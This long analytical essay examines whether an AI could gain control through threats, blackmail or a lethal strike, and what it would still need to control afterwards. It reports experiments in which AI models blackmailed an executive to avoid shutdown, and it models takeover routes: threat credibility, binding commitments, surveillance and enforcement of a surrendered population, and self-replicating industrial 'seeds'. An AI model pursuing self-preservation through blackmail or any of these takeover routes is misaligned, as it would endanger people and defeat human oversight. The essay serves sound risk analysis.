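China's position in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, was stronger because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them. Its magnet exports fell by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and some carmakers had to stop production lines. Over the next few months the two governments cut their tariffs, and the United States lifted some of its own export restrictions in return for faster licences.

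In October China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month the two sides agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the new controls, while the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

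Those were real concessions, and China got them with a product that makes up a tiny part of the world economy. The rare-earth market is worth several billion dollars a year, while 0.1% of world output is over $100 billion. So share of output is a poor guide to economic leverage, as it was to destructive power. Leverage depends on whether customers can go without the product or buy it from someone else. An AI that ran something essential, such as a payment system or the software in most factories, could in principle threaten to stop working.

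But this sort of leverage depends on continuing to control the supply, and using it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the main American rare-earth miner and guaranteed it a minimum price for its output. China also lost sales while it restricted magnet exports. The controls won China relief from American measures, but they didn't give it a say in how Americans govern themselves.

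Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data and charge for its return, are closer to an AI's position. They have little property to attack and are hard to find. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut down its pipeline after an attack and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin. American investigators later recovered most of the bitcoin. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million, less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion the attack cost it that year.

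After the ransom was paid, one of the hackers complained that the gang had kept all of it, and a second gang then demanded more money for the same data. Experiences like this may be one reason fewer victims pay. Coveware, which handles ransomware cases, reported that about 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only 23% did in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups also make it easier to refuse, since a company that can restore its own data has less to lose.

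In 2022 the Conti gang hacked much of Costa Rica's government, demanded $10 million and then $20 million, and said it wanted to overthrow the government. The new president declared a national emergency and refused to pay. The attack disrupted tax collection, customs and health services for weeks, but the government stayed in office.

### How often do sanctions succeed?

Economic sanctions provide many more cases. In the standard study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues looked at about 200 attempts since the First World War and judged that roughly a third had succeeded. About half succeeded when the sanctioning country wanted a modest change of policy, and around 30% when it wanted to change the regime.

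These figures depend on a scoring system. The researchers rated, from 1 to 4, how far the sanctioning country got its way and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partial victory to which sanctions contributed substantially therefore counts (3 × 3 = 9), while a complete victory to which they contributed only a little does not (4 × 2 = 8).

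The political scientist Robert Pape thought this success rate was far too high. In 1997 he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, which lowered the rate from 35% to about 4%. He judged that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the study, objected that Pape was testing whether sanctions could work alone, when governments normally combine them with other pressure. I think each gave a sensible answer to a different question. A government choosing its policy wants to know whether sanctions help. Pape's question is more useful for the decisive-act model, because in that model a threat can work without an army to follow it up.

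Both counts may still underestimate how often economic threats work, because datasets of imposed sanctions leave out governments that gave in before any sanctions began. Downes and Glaser made the same point about nuclear crises.

Publicly threatened sanctions can fail quickly too. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs of 10% from February, rising to 25% in June, unless they agreed to a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. European governments discussed retaliation, and share prices fell. Four days after the threat, Trump withdrew it, citing the outline of an agreement with the head of NATO, though Denmark had not given up the island. The demand was for territory, the tariffs would also have hurt American importers, and the targeted countries were richer together than any one of them was alone.

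### Would an AI try blackmail?

People made all of these threats. There is also some evidence, mostly from artificial tests, about whether current AI systems make threats. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment published in June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put an AI in charge of email at an invented company. The AI learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down that afternoon. Nobody told it to use this information.

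Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, running the main version 100 times for each model. In that version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the AI few other ways of avoiding shutdown, and they had put the compromising message where it would find it. So 96% isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail people at work. The models may also have suspected a test. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was being tested. (That comparison comes from a different version of the experiment.)

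Anthropic has reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer use blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but the test is now famous, and the difference between 55% and 7% gives reason to wonder how much of the improvement comes from models recognising the test.

The experiment measured whether an AI would send the threat, not whether the executive would give in. Even if he had, the AI would have gained only a cancelled shutdown and a hold over one man, which he could have ended by confessing to his wife. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, reported a milder case outside a test. He said an AI agent had published a blog post attacking him after he rejected its code. He still refused to accept the code.

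## What would an AI still have to control after a strike or a surrender?

Even if blackmail had saved the AI in Anthropic's test from being shut down, the AI would still have needed people to power and repair its servers. An AI that defeated or frightened the whole world could be in much the same position. What it had to control afterwards would depend on who was still alive and how much of its own upkeep it could do.

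### After a strike

If a strike killed or disabled most people, the AI would have no opponent to govern, but it would also lose the people who maintain it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need everything that keeps the AIs running, including robots, power stations, mines and factories. AIs would have to reach this stage before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either. But Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over the world earlier, while people still did essential physical work for them.

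Without human workers, an AI would lose power first. A data centre typically has enough diesel to run for a day or two without the grid, and the grid needs people to deliver fuel and repair lines. Then the computers would start to break down. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the restarts with little human help, which would also help an AI running on its own, but software can't replace a failed chip.

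Making new chips would be harder still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, each with over 100,000 parts. Other companies supply the parts, the chemicals and the very pure quartz. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee didn't dispute this.

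In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study he led on what an AI would need to kill everyone. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change. They concluded that detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease or climate change, although either would be immensely hard to bring about.

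The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to carry on without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

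The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found overall that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

Extinction is a much stricter test than takeover. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But 800,000 scattered survivors couldn't field an army, so such a disease would remove an AI's opponents nearly as well as extinction would.

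The survivors also couldn't run a chip industry. Even if the AI found them all and made them work, they would fill less than a tenth of a workforce of ten million. A strike big enough to end human resistance would therefore also ruin an AI that wasn't self-sufficient.

### Can machines maintain themselves yet?

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee thinks the chance of one existing within 20 years is less than 10%. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

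Robots are still few and mostly inflexible. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, roughly one for every 800 workers worldwide, and most of them repeat a narrow set of movements. Cotra estimates that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but she says these aren't very useful yet. She thinks this is mainly because the AI that controls them is still poor, though it is improving quickly.

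Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Human hands are extremely sensitive, and they heal. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He also expects progress to be slow even once the technology works. He once saw a company's delivery robots carrying lunch around a university campus, and six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

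Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that hardware isn't what holds robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, so fairly simple machinery can do skilled work when it is controlled competently. New factories also don't have to be designed for human hands. This seems to answer Lee's point about dexterity well, but his point about wear less well, because human mechanics maintained those machines.

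An AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because it's profitable, and that an intelligent enough AI could learn by trial and error. If she's right, an AI that struck after years of watching the work would be far better prepared than one that struck early.

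Once machines could do everything, they might multiply quickly. Using the US government's 2017 records of what 402 industries buy from each other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The industrial explosion*, an analysis of how AI could speed up physical production, reaches a similar figure for robot factories. The world's robot population took six years to double most recently. Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which would take about 60 years at that pace and about ten years at one doubling a year.

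These forecasts assume an AI that can do all the mental work people can, and Binder says current systems aren't close to that. They also start from an intact economy. Binder notes that the factories and machines needed to automate production don't exist yet, so today's economy would have to build them.

Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in twenty. Output could then grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. But a strike that killed these people would stop everything that depended on their work. An AI economy could therefore be 95% automated and large enough to dominate the world, but still be unable to survive without people.

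### When would carrying out the threat pay?

An AI's dependence on people weakens its threat to kill them. Suppose its present position is worth 5 to it, success after destroying human civilisation would be worth 100, and failing to rebuild would be worth nothing. If r is its chance of rebuilding, carrying out the threat is worth 100r on average. That beats its present position only if

100r > 5

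or r > 5%. An AI with a few thousand unreliable robots would probably fall far short of this, so people would have good reason to think it was bluffing.

The threshold for r depends on how well the AI is doing. If people were about to delete it, its position might be worth only 0.1, and it would gain by carrying out the threat even if r were just above 0.1%. An attack on the AI could therefore turn a bluff into a real threat. If governments gave in and the value of its position rose to 50, r would have to be above 50%. Successful blackmail gives the AI more to lose, which makes its next threat less believable unless it has used the concessions to build industry of its own.

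People can't observe r directly. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it's above the threshold, and therefore a 20% chance that the AI will punish a refusal. By the compliance formula, they will then accept a demand only if complying is less than a fifth as bad for them as destruction, even if they trust the AI to spare them once they comply. The AI could try to show them that r is high by revealing its robots and factories, but then they would know what to bomb.

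An AI with a low r might instead bind itself to carry out the threat even at a loss. Let r be 1%, so that destruction is worth only 1 to it and it would normally back down. If it commits itself irrevocably, people give in with probability c, which raises its position to 50. The commitment is then worth

50c + 1 × (1 − c)

which is more than 5 if c is above about 8%. So it could make sense for the AI to bind itself to do something it would later regret. But this is an enormous gamble. If c were 10%, the commitment would end in destruction nine times out of ten, and the AI would almost never recover. An AI that disliked risk would want much better odds, and one that couldn't prove it was bound would gain nothing.

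### A seed that could regrow industry

Carl Shulman thinks advanced technology might remove this dependence. He told Patel that a few remote sites might hold enough equipment to "build the tools to build the tools" and gradually rebuild an industrial civilisation. Once AIs had these sites, he said, nothing would stop them from using weapons of mass destruction against everything outside them. In the formula, r would be high, and the AI could then make a believable threat or strike without one.

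Shulman compares the seed to digital storage, which can hold the contents of the Library of Congress without its huge collection of books. Similarly, a flexible machine like a future 3D printer might replace many specialised factories. It could be worse than the factories at every job, as long as it made new parts faster than its old ones wore out.

If a seed's machines last five years on average, about 20% of them wear out each year. If the seed can build new machines equal to only 15% of its stock each year, it shrinks by 5% a year and loses half its machines in about 14 years. At 40%, it grows by 20% a year and goes from 1,000 machines to 10 million in about 50 years. An AI with no surviving enemies could wait that long. It could also scavenge chips and motors from abandoned buildings, giving a shrinking seed more time to improve before the supply ran out.

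Shulman himself calls the seed "a very extreme technological demand". He says the equipment would have to be very large with current technology, and the AI would have to develop more advanced technology to make it compact. A very large seed would be hard to hide or protect. The AI's computers would also be vulnerable early on. The leading chips Shulman described in 2023 had up to 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so an 80-terabyte AI would need at least 500 of them. Smaller versions could run on fewer chips but would lose some of the AI's abilities.

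Cotra says AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines partly based on biology. She finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely, while Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. Shulman says it would make takeover much easier if feasible, but he prefers to discuss routes that need less invention.

### How near are the weapons?

Developers' own evaluations suggest that AI is closer to having dangerous weapons than to being able to keep running without people. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

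In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "High", the first of its models to get that rating. Binder reports that the American government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

These findings don't mean that an AI can threaten to kill most of humanity. A high rating for hacking implies that a model could seriously damage computers and the services that depend on them, which is a much smaller threat. Anthropic's finding about attackers concerns people who already have money and equipment and can do physical work. An AI acting alone would still have to gain control of the physical systems on RAND's list.

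These ratings also don't measure r, the chance that an AI could rebuild afterwards. If the weapons become available before an AI is self-sufficient, there could be years when it could do terrible damage but not survive the consequences. A strike during that period would be suicidal for an AI that wanted to go on pursuing its goals. A threat might still work, though, if people overestimated r or believed that the AI had bound itself to carry it out.

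### After a surrender

An AI that accepted a surrender would keep a human workforce, which could be extremely valuable. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could increase physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots replace them. In that estimate, workers would be about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

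Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society at least a decade before robots could replace people. The AI would make all the high-level decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. He hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

However, much of the obedience the AI needed would consist of people doing their usual jobs. An engineer who keeps a power station running for an AI also keeps her own home supplied with electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so an engineer who shut the station down would mostly hurt her neighbours. An AI could probably get people to do this work with little pressure. It would have more trouble getting them to build robots that served only the AI, especially if they expected the robots to replace them.

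Patel raised the possibility of human resistance with Shulman, pointing out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to much poorer opponents, some of them using decades-old weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could still destroy any fixed position, but ethical, legal and reputational limits meant they couldn't easily stop insurgents from attacking people one at a time. He thinks an AI would be overwhelmingly good at stopping such attacks, because it could watch and listen to everybody through billions of smartphones. It could also force people to carry devices that would kill them if they rebelled, a possibility he takes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Satellites and other sensors could find anyone who escaped this system.

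Controlling people takes enforcers as well as surveillance. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives a common minimum of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. In Afghanistan in 2011, foreign and Afghan forces together came to roughly 15 per 1,000. At the manual's ratio, an AI ruling eight billion people would need 160 million enforcers. Good surveillance could greatly reduce that number by telling them exactly where to go, but the AI would still need some on the ground. Until it had enough robots, it would have to rely on human police and watch them too.

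Shulman assumes that the government has already surrendered, so the AI can give orders from the top. There are precedents for ruling a large population through its own people. Britain governed about 300 million people in India with roughly a thousand senior civil servants, because Indians filled most of the army, the police and the lower offices. The United States also worked through local governments in South Vietnam and Afghanistan, but South Vietnam fell two years after American combat troops left, and the Afghan government collapsed while the last American troops were leaving.

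Unlike the Americans in Afghanistan, an AI would have no home to return to. But the collapse of the Afghan government suggests that officials might quickly stop obeying an AI if they thought it could no longer punish them or protect them from their own people. The AI would have to keep its threat believable for as long as it needed those officials.

Surveillance would also be less useful against people who pretended to cooperate. Prisoners forced to build V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany sabotaged some of the rockets, even though guards hanged suspected saboteurs. A camera can show a technician adjusting a machine, but the AI would have to understand the machine to tell whether he adjusted it badly on purpose.

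While only the workers had that knowledge, the AI would struggle to detect sabotage and couldn't kill the saboteurs without losing what they knew. But it could learn their jobs by watching them, and would need them less as it learned more. I think Shulman is right that an open rebellion would probably fail against an AI with this much surveillance, but less convincing about quiet sabotage in the early years. The phones and networks the AI used to watch people would also need human maintenance.

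### If the threat only buys time

An AI that uses its threat only to buy time, as in Shulman's early scenario, doesn't have to govern anyone outside its own sites. But it has to become independent of people before they find a way to escape the threat.

Lee has argued that nobody could build a powerful army unnoticed. In a comment beneath an Understanding AI article, he wrote that large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the person in charge, and workers would get suspicious. The government would then shut the project down. A threat of mass killing could prevent the shutdown, because a government that knew where the factories were might be too frightened to act against them.

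The speed at which the AI can build is as important as its weapon, because people could meanwhile develop defences against the weapon, search for the AI's computers or build trustworthy AIs to help them. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of making the threat harmless. The AI would then have a 73% chance of becoming independent if it needed three years, 35% if it needed ten, and about 0.5% if it needed 50, which is Lee's median guess for self-sufficiency.

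Binder's estimates suggest that this would take years even in good conditions. If AI could do all human mental work and draw on the whole American economy, he expects that electricity generation would take about four years to double and that robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. An AI confined to a few protected sites would start with much less, but it would also have less to build if its only goal were to keep itself running.

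As the AI's industry grew, r would rise, and a threat that began as a bluff could become real. People would therefore do best to refuse early, much as a declining state may fight before the balance of power shifts against it. Shulman's claim that refusing would mean certain death is true only if the AI would gain by carrying out the threat or has already bound itself to do so. Governments would have to judge this without knowing r, and a mistake could kill most of their citizens.

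One reader of the Understanding AI article suggested keeping AI dependent on people by banning robots that could do the repair work people do now, arguing that governments could check a robot's dexterity more easily than its internet connection. A ban would keep r low but also give up most of the benefits of automation. Binder doubts that countries would resist those benefits for long, since any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

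### What a decisive act leaves to control

| What the AI would have to control | After a strike | After a surrender | While a threat buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and armies | Removed | Left in place, through officials who obey | Mostly postponed, but they must not attack |
| Ordinary people | Removed, except for survivors | Left in place for as long as it needs them | Postponed |
| Power, repairs and chips | Left in place, without human help | Left in place, with human help | Left in place until it can replace human help |
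| A believable threat | Removed | Left in place | Left in place |
| Rival AIs | Left in place if they survive | Left in place | Left in place |

A decisive act can remove an AI's need to govern people, but the AI must still control enough industry to keep itself running, unless it doesn't care what happens after the strike. That industry might amount to far less than half of the world economy.

Rival AIs could remain a problem even with no people left. Shulman points out that AI factions that coordinated badly could destroy each other. A faction that lost most of its own industry while killing humanity would be weaker against any rival that had protected its factories.
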